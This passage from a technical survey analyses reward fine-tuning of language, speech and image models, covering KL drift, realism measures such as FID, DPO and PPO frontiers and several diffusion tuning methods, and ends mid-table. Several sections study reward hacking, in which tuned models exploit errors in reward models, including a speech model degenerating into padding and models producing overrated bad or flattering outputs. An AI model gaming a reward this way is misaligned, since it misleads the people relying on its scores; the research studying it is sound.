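
Whether this drift reduces realism depends on which outputs conditioning removes. The conditioned model produces only the base model's successful outputs, in their original proportions, so a judge could tell the two models apart only by noticing that the conditioned one never fails. If natural outputs for the prompt always pass the checker, removing the failures brings the model closer to the distribution of natural outputs. But if the checker wrongly rejects natural outputs, as GenEval's detector did with the purple toy bear, conditioning removes them too, and realism may suffer. The drift is $\log(1/s)$ in both cases.

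Training can do much worse than conditioning. Dymetman points out that without a drift penalty, a model that repeats one correct answer earns the same perfect score as one that keeps all the base model's correct answers. A small penalty favours variety in theory, but a neural network may not be able to represent the conditioned model exactly, in which case training can only produce one of the possible approximations.

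Dymetman illustrates that choice with five possible outputs, three of which pass. Conditioning the model on passing gives those three outputs probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One candidate model passes 93% of the time and has a total variation distance of 0.07 from the conditioned model. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output, and its distance is 0.54. When the penalty weight is below about 0.064, the repetitive candidate scores higher on the objective, because its 5-point advantage in pass rate outweighs the penalty for its extra drift. Lowering the penalty to raise the pass rate can therefore destroy variety unnecessarily, since the conditioned model always passes and still varies its output.

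### The probability-quality tradeoff

*A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* describes a different relation, between average reward and average log-probability under the base model. Its main proposition concerns a corpus of $N$ texts $y_1, \dots, y_N$ drawn independently from one tuned model $q$. If that model is the tilted distribution, then with high probability

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \log b(y_i) + \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N r(y_i) \approx \log Z - H(q),$$

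where $H(q) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(y)]$ is the entropy of the tuned model, a measure of its variety. The right-hand side is constant, so a higher average reward must go with a lower average log-probability.

The proof takes the logarithm of the tilted distribution,

$$\log q(y) = \log b(y) + \tfrac1\beta r(y) - \log Z,$$

and averages it over the corpus. By the law of large numbers, the average of $\log q(y_i)$ approaches $-H(q)$. Information theorists call the corpora for which it lies within $\varepsilon$ of that value the typical set. Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of falling outside the set to $V/(N\varepsilon^2)$, where $V$ is the variance of $\log q(y)$. For transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the researchers prove that this chance shrinks exponentially with $N$.

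The proposition is correct but weaker than the word "tradeoff" suggests. The law of large numbers also applies to each average separately, so the average reward and the average log-probability each converge to a fixed value. Ordinary samples from one model therefore cluster around a single point on the line, and longer corpora only cluster more tightly.

To see a linear relationship between reward and log-probability, the researchers had to build corpora with very different average log-probabilities. They did this in a toy experiment with 1,000 artificial strings, where the correlation was −0.92 among corpora in the typical set.

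The researchers also tested a real model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using sampling adaptors, which are rules that change the probabilities of the next word during generation. Top-$k$ sampling, for instance, allows only the $k$ most probable words, and a higher temperature makes improbable words more common. The researchers generated 2,000 texts with each of 25 combinations of adaptor and temperature, then resampled these into 50,000 large corpora. Across corpora, the correlation between log-probability and reward was −0.93. Higher temperatures gave lower log-probability and higher reward, so a user can adjust the balance between the two without retraining the model.

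The rank correlation among individual texts was positive, at 0.38. The researchers present the reversal as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are compared. Averages of independent draws from one distribution have the same correlation as the draws themselves, so corpora from a single setting would probably also show a positive correlation. The strong negative correlation comes from differences between the 25 settings, so the 50,000 corpora are much weaker evidence than 50,000 independent observations would be.

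The proposition doesn't fully explain those differences either. An adaptor changes the distribution of texts, so the average of $\log q(y)$ no longer has to equal $-H(q)$, and the constant can vary between settings. For truncation rules such as top-$k$, the researchers show that the result is a tilted version of the truncated base model if the rule removes the same words from both models. The line for Llama 2 is therefore mainly an empirical finding about one model and its reward.

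The researchers also tested a model trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that needs no separate reward model. They computed a reward from the ratio $q(y)/b(y)$ and found a correlation of −0.97. However, this reward falls whenever $b(y)$ rises and $q(y)$ stays the same, so part of the negative correlation follows from how the reward is defined.

A linear relation among samples from one tuned model can't be a limit on all models, because $\beta$, $Z$ and $H(q)$ differ from model to model. For example, suppose a base model produces $a$ with probability 0.7 and $c$ with probability 0.3, and the reward is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $c$. With $\beta = 1$, tilting raises the probability of $a$ to 0.864. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.86, and the average log-probability under the base model rises from −0.61 to −0.47. Tuning improves both quantities, even though the proposition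 holds for the tuned model.

### High likelihood is not realism

In that example, the tuned model's outputs became more probable under the base model even though it had drifted by 0.074 nats. To see how this can happen, let $p$ be any reference distribution and $\hat X$ an output drawn from $q$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(\hat X)] = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(\hat X)] - \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q(\hat X)}{p(\hat X)}\right] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

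Blau and Michaeli print this equation with a plus sign before the entropy, but with the usual definition of entropy the sign must be minus. A generator can therefore raise its average log-likelihood by producing less varied output. In the two-output example, with the base model as the reference, tuning lowered the entropy from 0.61 to 0.40 nats. This drop was larger than the 0.074 nats of drift, so the average log-likelihood rose.

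The effect grows with the size of the output. Suppose natural sequences consist of 100 independent tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Their average log-probability is −61.1 nats, while the most probable sequence, 100 heads in a row, has a log-probability of −35.7 nats. A generator that always produces this sequence scores about 25 nats higher than the natural average, but its KL divergence from the natural distribution is 35.7 nats, and a judge would almost never mistake its output for a natural sequence.

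### Drift is not distance from nature

Drift doesn't take account of the base model's own errors. With $p$ as the natural distribution and $b$ as the base model,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,b) + \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{b(y)}{p(y)}\right].$$

The last term is positive if the tuned model favours outputs the base model produces too often, and negative if it favours those the base model produces too rarely. The term is always zero only if the base model is perfect, in which case the reward-drift frontier is the adherence-realism function for the KL divergence.

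The two-output model shows how much this term can matter. The rows of the table differ only in the natural probability of $a$. In every row, tuning raises the probability of $a$ from 0.70 to 0.864, with the same gain in reward and the same drift of 0.074 nats.

| Natural probability of $a$ | Base model's KL from nature | Tuned model's KL from nature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.074 |
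| 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.295 |

The same fine-tuning removes almost all of the base model's error in the first row and more than triples it in the last. We can't tell which happened by measuring reward and drift, because neither depends on nature.

Drift limits how much realism, measured in total variation, can change. By the triangle inequality, the tuned model's distance from nature differs from the base model's by at most $\mathrm{TV}(q,b)$, which Pinsker's inequality limits to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,b)/2}$. A drift of 0.02 nats can therefore raise or lower the distance from nature by at most 0.1. At 2 nats, the minimum for a gain of $2\sigma$, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out because total variation never exceeds 1. A very small drift guarantees that the tuned model is about as realistic as its base, but a large drift doesn't show that it has become less realistic.

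## How can an experiment tell a true limit from a weak method?

An experiment needs a separate measure of realism because drift doesn't show how far a model's output is from natural output. It also needs to test whether a better method could keep more realism at the same level of adherence.

### What the measures of realism miss

The most common measure for images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network that has learned to recognise objects turns each picture into a list of features. The FID compares only the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of those features for natural pictures ($p$) and generated ones ($q$):

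$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_p - \mu_q\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_p + \Sigma_q - 2\left(\Sigma_p^{1/2}\,\Sigma_q\,\Sigma_p^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

This is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances. Freirich and colleagues, who apply the same formula to patches of pixels, point out that its value never exceeds the squared distance between the actual distributions. An FID of zero therefore doesn't prove that the distributions match. For example, a fair coin that gives −1 or 1 has the same mean and variance as a standard Gaussian, so the formula gives 0. The true Wasserstein-2 distance is 0.64, and a judge could tell the two apart every time.

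Small samples also inflate the FID. Researchers compute similar distances from the features of other networks, such as CLIP for images or audio classifiers for sound, and each version misses differences that its network's features don't capture. The usual FID pools pictures over all prompts, so a model that draws dogs for cat prompts and cats for dog prompts could get a perfect score.

Precision and coverage distinguish between generating unnatural pictures and failing to generate some natural ones. Both use a ball around each natural picture in feature space, just large enough to reach, for example, its fifth-nearest natural neighbour. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall inside at least one ball, and coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one generated picture. A model that can produce only a tenth of all natural photographs has high precision but a coverage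 of about 10%.

Neither precision nor coverage is very sensitive to the proportions in which a model produces different kinds of pictures. Suppose a model takes three quarters of its pictures from one half of the natural distribution, so that its total variation distance from that distribution is 0.25. With natural and generated samples of equal size, its precision would be about the same as a perfect copy's, and its coverage would be 93% instead of 97%.

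Diversity scores, such as the average difference between pictures for the same prompt, don't use natural pictures, so a model that gets a prompt wrong in many ways can score higher than natural pictures would. The score is evidence about realism only if researchers also compute it for natural pictures that match the prompt.

For speech, listeners usually rate recordings from 1 to 5, and the average is the mean opinion score. They judge recordings one at a time, so a voice that always reads a sentence with the same melody could get full marks. Networks such as UTMOS and SCOREQ are trained to predict these ratings. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested how often listeners preferred the recording that a predictor scored higher. In a collection with many audible defects, SCOREQ matched listeners' preferences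 91% of the time. For recordings from four commercial systems, no single predictor matched them more than 53% of the time, and choosing the longer recording worked about as well.

The listeners hardly agreed on those clean recordings either. When the researchers split the 15 raters of each pair into two random halves, the two majorities picked the same recording only 53% of the time. The predictors still recognised clean recordings with added noise in at least 98% of cases. The predictors can detect obvious damage, but a small difference in score between two clean systems means little.

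For text, researchers can train a detector, a classifier that tries to tell a model's output from human writing. Its accuracy has a direct meaning, because no judge can be right more often than $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}$. If a detector is right on a share $a$ of new texts, half of them human, then

$$\mathrm{TV} \ge 2a - 1.$$

If a detector tells human text from model text with 90% accuracy, the distance between them is at least 0.8. A detector's failure doesn't show that the distance is small, since a better one might succeed. The human texts also need to match the model's in topic, length and format, or the detector may pick up those differences instead.

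Most fine-tuning studies report none of these comparisons with natural data. They report drift from the base model, diversity, or a second reward model's scores, such as the DeQA grades in the GenEval experiment. These metrics can reveal damage, but they don't measure distance from the natural distribution.

### Beating a measured frontier

A frontier drawn from training runs shows only what those runs achieved. If another method uses the same base model and reward function but reaches a higher reward at the same drift, the first frontier was not the limit.

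Language models provide a clear example. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. They start from the tilted distribution, the best possible generator under a drift penalty, and solve its formula for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{q(y)}{b(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

In a standard model of human choices, the probability that someone prefers one text to another depends only on the difference between the texts' rewards. The unknown term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for both texts, so it cancels out of this difference. DPO can therefore train the generator on pairs of texts, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, without first training a reward model.

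The researchers compared DPO with PPO on a task where they knew the true reward. A version of GPT-2 trained on film reviews had to continue a review in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. They trained 22 models across all methods, with different settings, and measured reward and drift every 100 steps. DPO had the highest reward at every level of drift. It beat PPO even when PPO used the classifier's scores directly and DPO used only which of two texts scored higher.

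So PPO's shortfall came from the training method, since an inaccurate reward can't explain it and both methods started from the same base model. But DPO's frontier isn't necessarily the limit. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that DPO can converge to something other than the tilted distribution when an assumption behind its equivalence to RLHF fails.

Whether PPO or DPO ranks higher also depends on the experiment. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on three tasks and measured how often a judge model preferred its answers to the original model's. PPO won 78.8% of comparisons on average, while DPO won 75.5% when trained on a fixed set of pairs and 83.6% when it received new pairs during training. The levels of drift differed, so these win rates don't show which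 method has the better frontier.

*Beyond Importance Sampling* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports further gains from a method that changes how much each sampled text influences an update. The method gives little weight to texts whose probability has changed a lot since the model generated them, and also accounts for the distance from the original model. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it achieved 14.8% more reward than PPO with 16% less drift, averaged over three runs. It also drifted 53% less than GRPO while achieving more reward. These results show that PPO and GRPO had not reached the limit in those runs.

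He and colleagues also report a better frontier, but their comparison is harder to interpret. Their method penalises distance from a blend of the base model and the model's own most recent version, and their plot measures the method's drift by this blended distance. With a weight of 0.1 on the base model, a model 10 nats from its base but close to its recent version would be plotted at no more than about 1 nat. The plot therefore doesn't show that the method earns more reward at the same drift from the base model.

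### Computing the limit

For drift, researchers can estimate the limit without first finding a better training method. The highest possible value of the penalised objective is $J^* = \beta\log Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over the base model's outputs. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) points out that researchers can estimate $J^*$ by drawing many outputs from the base model and scoring them. Suppose 30% of the base model's answers pass a test and the penalty weight is 0.1. Then $J^*$ is 0.88, which the tilted distribution reaches by passing almost every time with a drift of 1.2 nats. If a trained model passes 90% of the time with a drift of 2 nats, its value is $0.9 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.7$. The gap of 0.18 is due to the training method, including the network's limited capacity.

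The estimate of the optimum becomes unreliable when high-scoring outputs are rare. If one output in 10,000 passes, a sample of 100 will probably contain none, and the estimate will be far too low. Because the logarithm is concave, the estimate is too low on average for any sample size, so the method tends to look closer to the limit than it is.

A rough calculation suggests that the curves in the film review experiment could have been higher. If each review counts as either positive or negative, a model needs a drift of $\log(1/s)$ to write a positive review every time, where $s$ is the base model's share of positive continuations. Even for an opening with 5% positive continuations, that is 3.0 nats. Rafailov and colleagues set PPO's target drift at values from 3 to 12 nats. Their classifier gave graded scores, however, so the comparison is only approximate.

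### A numerical limit for restoration

In image restoration, researchers can estimate a limit on realism itself. The formula of Freirich and colleagues needs only the squared error $D^*$ of the least-squares estimate and that estimate's distance $P^*$ from the natural distribution. A network trained to minimise squared error approximates the least-squares estimate, so its error on test pictures approximates $D^*$. The Gaussian formula behind the FID, applied to pixels, gives a lower bound $G^*$ on $P^*$. Together they give

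$$D(P) \ge D^* + \bigl[(G^*-P)_+\bigr]^2.$$

The researchers used this bound to assess 12 algorithms that enlarge photographs fourfold. They treated EDSR, the most accurate of them, as the least-squares estimate and computed distances from 1.6 million patches of 9 by 9 pixels. None fell below the estimated curve. The researchers also extended the difference between EDSR's and ESRGAN's pictures slightly beyond ESRGAN's. This made the pictures more realistic by their measure, so ESRGAN had not reached perfect realism.

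The bound's accuracy depends on how well the network approximates the least-squares estimate. In the earlier Gaussian example, the best factor for the noisy number is 0.5. If a network had learned 0.6 instead, the estimated minimum error without a realism requirement would be 0.52, above the true 0.50. For perfect realism, the estimate would be 0.543, below the true 0.586, because the network's outputs already have nearly the right spread. An imperfect network can therefore make the extra error required for realism look smaller than it is.

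The limit is harder to estimate for prompt-driven generation than for image restoration. In restoration, researchers can make training pairs by damaging photographs, and squared error gives each input a single target that a network can learn. A general reward provides no such target, and the outputs that score highest may be strange pictures that are hard to find.

With the KL divergence as the measure of realism, there is a formula that looks more promising. For a single prompt and any $\beta > 0$,

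$$A^*(P) \le \beta P + \beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right].$$

This is the same average as before, but over natural outputs instead of the base model's. Estimating it would take many natural outputs for every prompt, but most collections have only one photograph per caption. To place a model on the resulting plot, researchers would also need its KL divergence from the distribution of natural outputs, which they can't compute.

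When the reward is pass-or-fail, an experiment can partly test whether a model's departure from natural output is avoidable. Suppose natural photographs pass a checker 80% of the time when paired with their own captions, and a tuned model passes 95% of the time on the same captions. Any generator with that higher pass rate must have an average conditional total variation distance from nature of at least 0.15, and an ideal generator would need no more than that. If a detector that also sees the captions is right 90% of the time, the tuned model's actual distance is at least 0.8, so at least 0.65 of it is unnecessary in principle. The test can reveal an avoidable loss, but it can't show that a model has reached the limit, because a detector gives only a lower bound on the distance.

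### When the reward is wrong

All these tests take the reward as given, but a reward model only approximates what people want, and training that exploits its mistakes can make outputs both less natural and less faithful to the instruction. Losing both isn't a tradeoff, because the user gains nothing in return. If true adherence peaks partway through training and then declines while realism also falls, the model at the peak was better on both.

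Asonitis and colleagues produced a loss of this kind in a speech model. They used several quality predictors as rewards, with the same base model and training algorithm, and checked the results with a predictor they had not trained against. Thirty listeners also made 300 comparisons between pairs of recordings, which the researchers converted into Elo ratings, as in chess.

| Reward | Separate predictor (UTMOS) | Listeners' Elo rating |
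|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.51 | 2098 |
| SCOREQ | 1.26 | 1675 |
| UTMOSv2 | 4.30 | 1915 |
| Distill-MOS | 4.48 | 2115 |
| Mixture of three signals | 4.56 | 2125 |

Training on SCOREQ raised the SCOREQ score almost to its maximum, but the audio degenerated into padding. Even with a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the score from a separate predictor fell to 1.23. A mixed reward that combined word accuracy with two quality predictors didn't cause this damage, so the collapse came from the SCOREQ reward. The mixed reward didn't clearly improve the speech, though, since the difference in Elo rating between the model trained on it and the base model was well within the margin of error.

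A KL penalty can fail in this way because it depends only on how probable an output is under the base model, not on whether the output's score is correct. *GARDO* (2025) shows this for image models by comparing two pictures that are equally probable under the base model. The penalty is the same for both, so how often the generator produces one relative to the other depends only on the reward. If the reward model wrongly scores the worse picture 0.1 higher and the penalty weight is 0.02, the generator that maximizes the penalized reward produces the worse picture $e^{0.1/0.02} = e^{5} \approx 148$ times as often as the better one.

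Some reward errors are less harmful. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the sum of the true value $V$ and an error $X$. They prove that if $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the average true value without bound. For example, if both are Gaussian with variance 1, the generator that maximizes the proxy at a drift of 2 nats gains 2.83 in proxy reward and 1.41 in true value. With an error-free reward, the same drift would gain 2 in true value, so the error reduces the benefit of training but does not eliminate it.

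Heavy-tailed errors, like heavy-tailed rewards, can raise the average proxy reward without limit with almost no drift, while the true value stays no higher than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They argue informally that, at a larger fixed drift, a model could earn more proxy reward by sacrificing quality to make its rare errors more extreme.

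This failure depends partly on the choice of penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the average reward bounded for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. This divergence penalises rare but large changes in probability more heavily.

Open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Kwa and colleagues also searched for texts that one of these models would give extreme scores. The best text they found was so improbable under a chat model that producing it 1% of the time would take more than 13 nats of drift, and doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

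Light tails alone aren't enough, however, because real errors often depend on quality. *How to post-train on a surrogate* analyses a model whose outputs are good except for a rare group of bad ones that the scorer overrates. Suppose 1% of outputs are bad, with a true value of −1 and a score of 1, while good outputs have a value and score of 0. With a penalty weight of 1, the generator with the best penalised score produces bad outputs 2.7% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, it produces them 99.6% of the time. A strong enough penalty limits the damage here, but it also limits any real improvement.

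The scorer is right on 99% of the base model's outputs, so checking more of them is an inefficient way to find its errors. The paper proves that if there are 100 different bad outputs and the penalty weight is 0.1, even 7,000 expert labels on the base model's outputs would probably leave enough errors for the tuned model to produce bad outputs at least 96% of the time. About 1,500 labels are enough if they come from a distribution built around the model already tuned against the faulty scorer. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattering answers, correcting the scorer with labels from such a distribution reduced exploitation of its errors, while labels on the base model's outputs did not.

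## What does reward fine-tuning cost image models in realism?

Most studies of fine-tuned image models measure how far a model has moved from its base, which is a poor measure of how far its pictures are from real photographs. Jacq, Couairon and colleagues (2026) measured that second distance directly in *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation*. They fine-tuned models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and plotted average reward against FID, a measure of the distance from real photographs, using 50,000 generated pictures for each point.

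### Frontiers measured against photographs

The base model was distilled, meaning it was a fast model trained to imitate a slower one. On 64-by-64-pixel pictures, the slow model had an FID of 1.19 and the fast one, which needs only eight steps per picture, had 1.26. The researchers then trained the fast model on four rewards, one at a time. The first was higher the closer a picture was to its own black-and-white version, and the second was higher when neighbouring pixels were similar. The third was the CLIP similarity between the picture and the word "red". The last was the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier confidently recognises the object in each picture and the objects vary between pictures.

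Their method, RMMD, generates a picture, adds noise to it, and removes the noise again in a single step. The reward grades the result $\hat y$, and its gradient shows how to change $\hat y$ to raise the score. The penalty on drift comes from two further networks. After the method adds a little more noise to $\hat y$, each network estimates the average clean picture that could lie behind the noise. One has learned from the tuned model's current output, and the other is a frozen reference from before the tuning. Each update pushes $\hat y$ in the direction

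$$\lambda\,\nabla r(\hat y) - \left(m_{\text{tuned}} - m_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the reward and the two $m$ are the estimates. If the estimates agree for every noisy picture, the tuned model and the reference generate the same distribution, and the penalty vanishes. If the tuned model's pictures have become too red, its estimate is redder than the reference's, and the difference pushes them back.

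This penalty applies to the distribution of pictures rather than to individual pictures. If two starting noises swapped pictures, the distribution would stay the same, but a penalty on the change in each picture would penalize both changes. Jacq and colleagues also use a simpler penalty of this second kind, the squared difference between the tuned and frozen models' predictions for the same noisy picture, and point out that it can reduce diversity. The average squared difference includes the variance of the tuned model's predictions, so a model that can adjust its randomness lowers the penalty by always predicting the average. Least-squares restoration produces blurred pictures for the same reason. Their model avoids this effect because its randomness comes from switching off parts of the network at random (dropout), which training doesn't adjust.

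RMMD achieved a better tradeoff between reward and realism than DRaFT and HyperNoise, two other ways of tuning the same distilled models, in every comparison at 64 and 512 pixels. DRaFT sends the reward's gradient back through the last one or two denoising steps, while HyperNoise changes only the noise from which the model starts. RMMD's advantage was largest for the CLIP reward and the Inception Score, which both come from neural networks. Since the base models and rewards were the same, DRaFT and HyperNoise lost more realism than necessary.

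The loss of realism is visible in the images. When the goal was the word "red", one version of DRaFT added red shadows and the other coloured everything red. When the goal was "Picasso" or "watercolor", HyperNoise mostly shifted the whole picture towards blue or white.

RMMD's own frontier can also be improved. In one ablation, the simple penalty alone did better than the distributional one alone on the CLIP reward, but worse on the two pixel rewards. A different way of choosing the noisy pictures also gave slightly better results on two rewards. A comparison with DI++, a method for models that generate a picture in one step, is less informative because the one-step model already had an FID of 2.65 before this tuning.

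Some of the gap between generated images and photographs also comes from the base model. Before any reward training, a two-step model at 512 pixels had an FID of 9.7 after distillation, and adding dropout lowered it to 5.4. Reward tuning never brought the FID below its starting value with any method, which is unsurprising given the four rewards used.

### Rewards that oppose realism by design

Most photographs are in colour, so a reward for black-and-white pictures conflicts with realism whatever the method. The exact limit has the same quadratic form as for a reward with a fixed target, if we square the distance between a picture and its grey version and measure realism by the Wasserstein-2 distance between pixels. Let $C$ be the root-mean-square distance between natural photographs and their grey versions. Then

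$$A^*(P) = -\bigl[(C-P)_+\bigr]^2.$$

This is because we can pair each generated picture with a natural one so that the root-mean-square distance between them is $P$. The colour in two pictures can't differ by more than the pictures do, so the generated pictures must keep at least $C-P$ of the colour. A generator reaches this limit by fading the colour in every photograph by the same fraction, $P/C$.

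As in restoration, the first gains sacrifice little realism. On a squared scale such as FID's, fading the colour by a tenth removes 19% of the penalty but adds only 1% of the distance that complete fading would. FID compares network features rather than pixels, so these figures don't carry over to the measured frontiers, but the example shows that even an unavoidable conflict can be mild at first.

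For "watercolor", the conflict between reward and realism depends on which images are used as the reference. A successful watercolour of a bullfinch is far from ImageNet's photographs of bullfinches, so it worsens FID. Someone who asked for a watercolour would compare it with other watercolours. The theorem would still apply with watercolours as the reference, but reward and realism would conflict much less.

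Restoration has a similar problem when developers tune a method on a quality score that doesn't compare the output with the original. In the earlier Gaussian example, the input is $Y = X + N$, where $X$ and $N$ each have variance 1. Suppose the score is contrast, measured as the standard deviation of the outputs, and tuning can change only the factor that multiplies $Y$.

| Output | Contrast score | Squared error | Distance from natural |
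|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5\,Y$ | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| $0.71\,Y$ | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0 |
| $Y$ | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

From the first row to the second, accuracy falls and realism rises, which is a true tradeoff along the optimal curve. From the second to the third, both get worse while the score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the score would mistake this for progress. The last "restoration" is just the noisy input, which scores high on contrast because of its noise.

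### Changing only the starting noise

HyperNoise comes from Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, who leave the image model $g$ frozen. They train a small network $f$ that adds a correction to the starting noise $z$, and minimise the average of

$$\tfrac12\|f(z)\|^2 - r\bigl(g(z+f(z))\bigr).$$

The first term limits drift. Shifting a standard Gaussian by a distance $m$ gives a KL divergence of $m^2/2$, so half the squared length of the correction approximates the drift of the noise. Sending two noise distributions through the same frozen model can't make them easier to tell apart, so the pictures drift no further than the noise does. This avoids having to compute the drift of the pictures, which the researchers consider too hard for very fast models.

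When the correction varies with the noise, the approximation omits a term of up to $d\,(-\log(1-L)-L)$, where $d$ is the number of noise values and $L$ limits how strongly $f$ can magnify differences between inputs. With 100,000 values and $L = 0.01$, this term could be as large as 5 nats. Eyring and colleagues start with a correction of zero, which keeps $L$ small at first, but they don't enforce a limit on it during training.

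To test the idea, they rewarded images from SANA-Sprint, a fast text-to-image model, for redness (the red channel minus the average of green and blue). They trained on 30 prompts and tested on four others: a parrot, a dolphin, a train and a car. As redness rose, direct fine-tuning lowered the images' ImageReward, a learned score of human preference, while HyperNoise largely preserved it. Direct fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times lower than HyperNoise did, because otherwise it soon produced plain red images.

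This test is small, and direct fine-tuning seems to have been run without a penalty on drift. The experiment therefore shows that limiting drift helps, but not that noise is the best place to limit it.

A larger experiment used about 70,000 prompts and a mixture of four reward models. With one-step generation, HyperNoise raised SANA-Sprint's GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.75, while direct fine-tuning on the same rewards lowered it to 0.67. With four steps, the base model scored 0.73, HyperNoise 0.77 and direct fine-tuning 0.62. Direct fine-tuning made the images follow prompts less accurately and also added drastic artefacts, while HyperNoise avoided both problems.

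A smaller loss of diversity remained. Over 50 pictures for each of 553 prompts, the average similarity between pictures for the same prompt rose from 0.780 to 0.825, measured with features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. The gap between that average and 1, the score for perfect similarity, shrank by a fifth. The perceptual difference between pictures also fell, from 0.608 to 0.592. Eyring and colleagues nonetheless describe the diversity as broadly unchanged. Some of the loss may be harmless, since the tuned model also followed the prompts more often.

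Jacq and colleagues' frontiers show that HyperNoise can be beaten with the same base model. They say this is because changing the noise affects only broad features of a picture, such as its overall colour. In theory, however, the right noise distribution reproduces the tilted distribution exactly, including fine details, so part of the shortfall must come from the small network and its training. The rest may come from the frozen model, because new noise can only make it produce pictures it could already produce. If it almost never draws a bullfinch in the style of Picasso, reweighting with modest drift won't make such pictures common.

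### Rewards for whole sets of pictures

All the penalties so far keep a model close to its base. A reward for realism itself would be more direct, but no fixed score for single pictures can provide one. Suppose the natural distribution had the highest possible average under some score. Every picture that occurs in nature would then need the top score, because otherwise a generator could raise the average by leaving out lower-scoring pictures. But then a generator that repeated one natural photograph forever would have the same average as nature.

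The argument works because the average of a fixed score is linear in the generator's probabilities. A score for a whole set of pictures, such as the negative FID, isn't linear in them, so it can be lower for a set of identical photographs than for a varied one.

In *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the same ImageNet model, SiT, with a reward that scores each picture and with one that scores the distribution of pictures. The base model had an FID of 8.30 at 256 by 256 pixels. When they trained it on ImageReward, which scores single pictures, until the score stopped rising, the FID rose to 34.26. The pictures within each class came to look much alike and developed strange rainbow patterns. Training the base model on FID instead lowered its FID to 5.77.

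FID normally requires about 50,000 pictures, which would make every update very slow and give all the pictures the same reward. Li and colleagues therefore keep a reference set of 5,000 generated pictures. They replace 50 of them with new pictures of the same classes and compute the FID of the altered set against real photographs. The reward for those 50 pictures is the negative of this FID. They repeat this with other groups of 50, train on the best quarter of the new pictures, and regenerate the reference set every ten steps. If the reference set contains too few brown dogs, a group with more brown dogs lowers the FID and earns a higher reward, even though no single picture in the group is better than the rest.

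Because FID was both the reward and the test, the model could have improved its score by exploiting errors in FID. A second distance, based on DINOv2 features, also fell, from 230 to 165, so the improvement isn't confined to one network's features. But the gain nearly disappeared when the researchers generated pictures without adding fresh noise at each step, so the model had partly adapted to one way of sampling.

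The experiment shows that the base model, with an FID of 8.30, had not reached the best realism its network could reach. A study that treated that score as the limit would have misplaced the tradeoff frontier. The experiment doesn't trace the frontier itself, because neither run combined the two rewards.

### The same score with different diversity

Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, combine an ordinary reward with a score for sets. They call the method DFR. The usual drift penalty for these models compares the directions in which the tuned and base networks move a noisy picture at each step. It limits the drift of the final pictures, but it also penalises a model that reaches the same pictures by a different route. DFR keeps a weaker version of this penalty and adds a bonus to each picture's reward.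 In its main variant, the bonus for a picture $y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim q}\,\|y-y'\|^{\,\alpha} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y''\sim b}\,\|y-y''\|^{\,\alpha},$$

where $q$ is the current model, $b$ is the base model, both answer the same prompt, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 2. The first term is large for pictures unlike the others the model now generates. The second lowers the bonus for pictures unlike those of the base model. The formula is the derivative of a distance between the two distributions, so adding the bonus to the reward penalises that distance.

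For example, suppose a prompt has two kinds of correct picture at a distance of 1 from each other, and the base model produces each half the time. If the tuned model now produces the first kind 90% of the time, a picture of that kind is on average 0.1 from the model's other pictures and 0.5 from the base model's, so its bonus is $0.1 - 0.5 = -0.4$. The bonus for the rare kind is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$. Training then makes the rare kind more common until the shares are equal again and both bonuses are zero. The task reward alone would never correct the imbalance because it is the same for both kinds.

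The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval and compared methods at the first checkpoint where each scored about 0.95. They measured diversity across 64 pictures per prompt with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity. They added their bonus to a training method called RAM, and the table shows the most diverse version of RAM that reached that score.

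| Method | Diversity on GenEval prompts | Diversity on general prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.302 | 0.274 |
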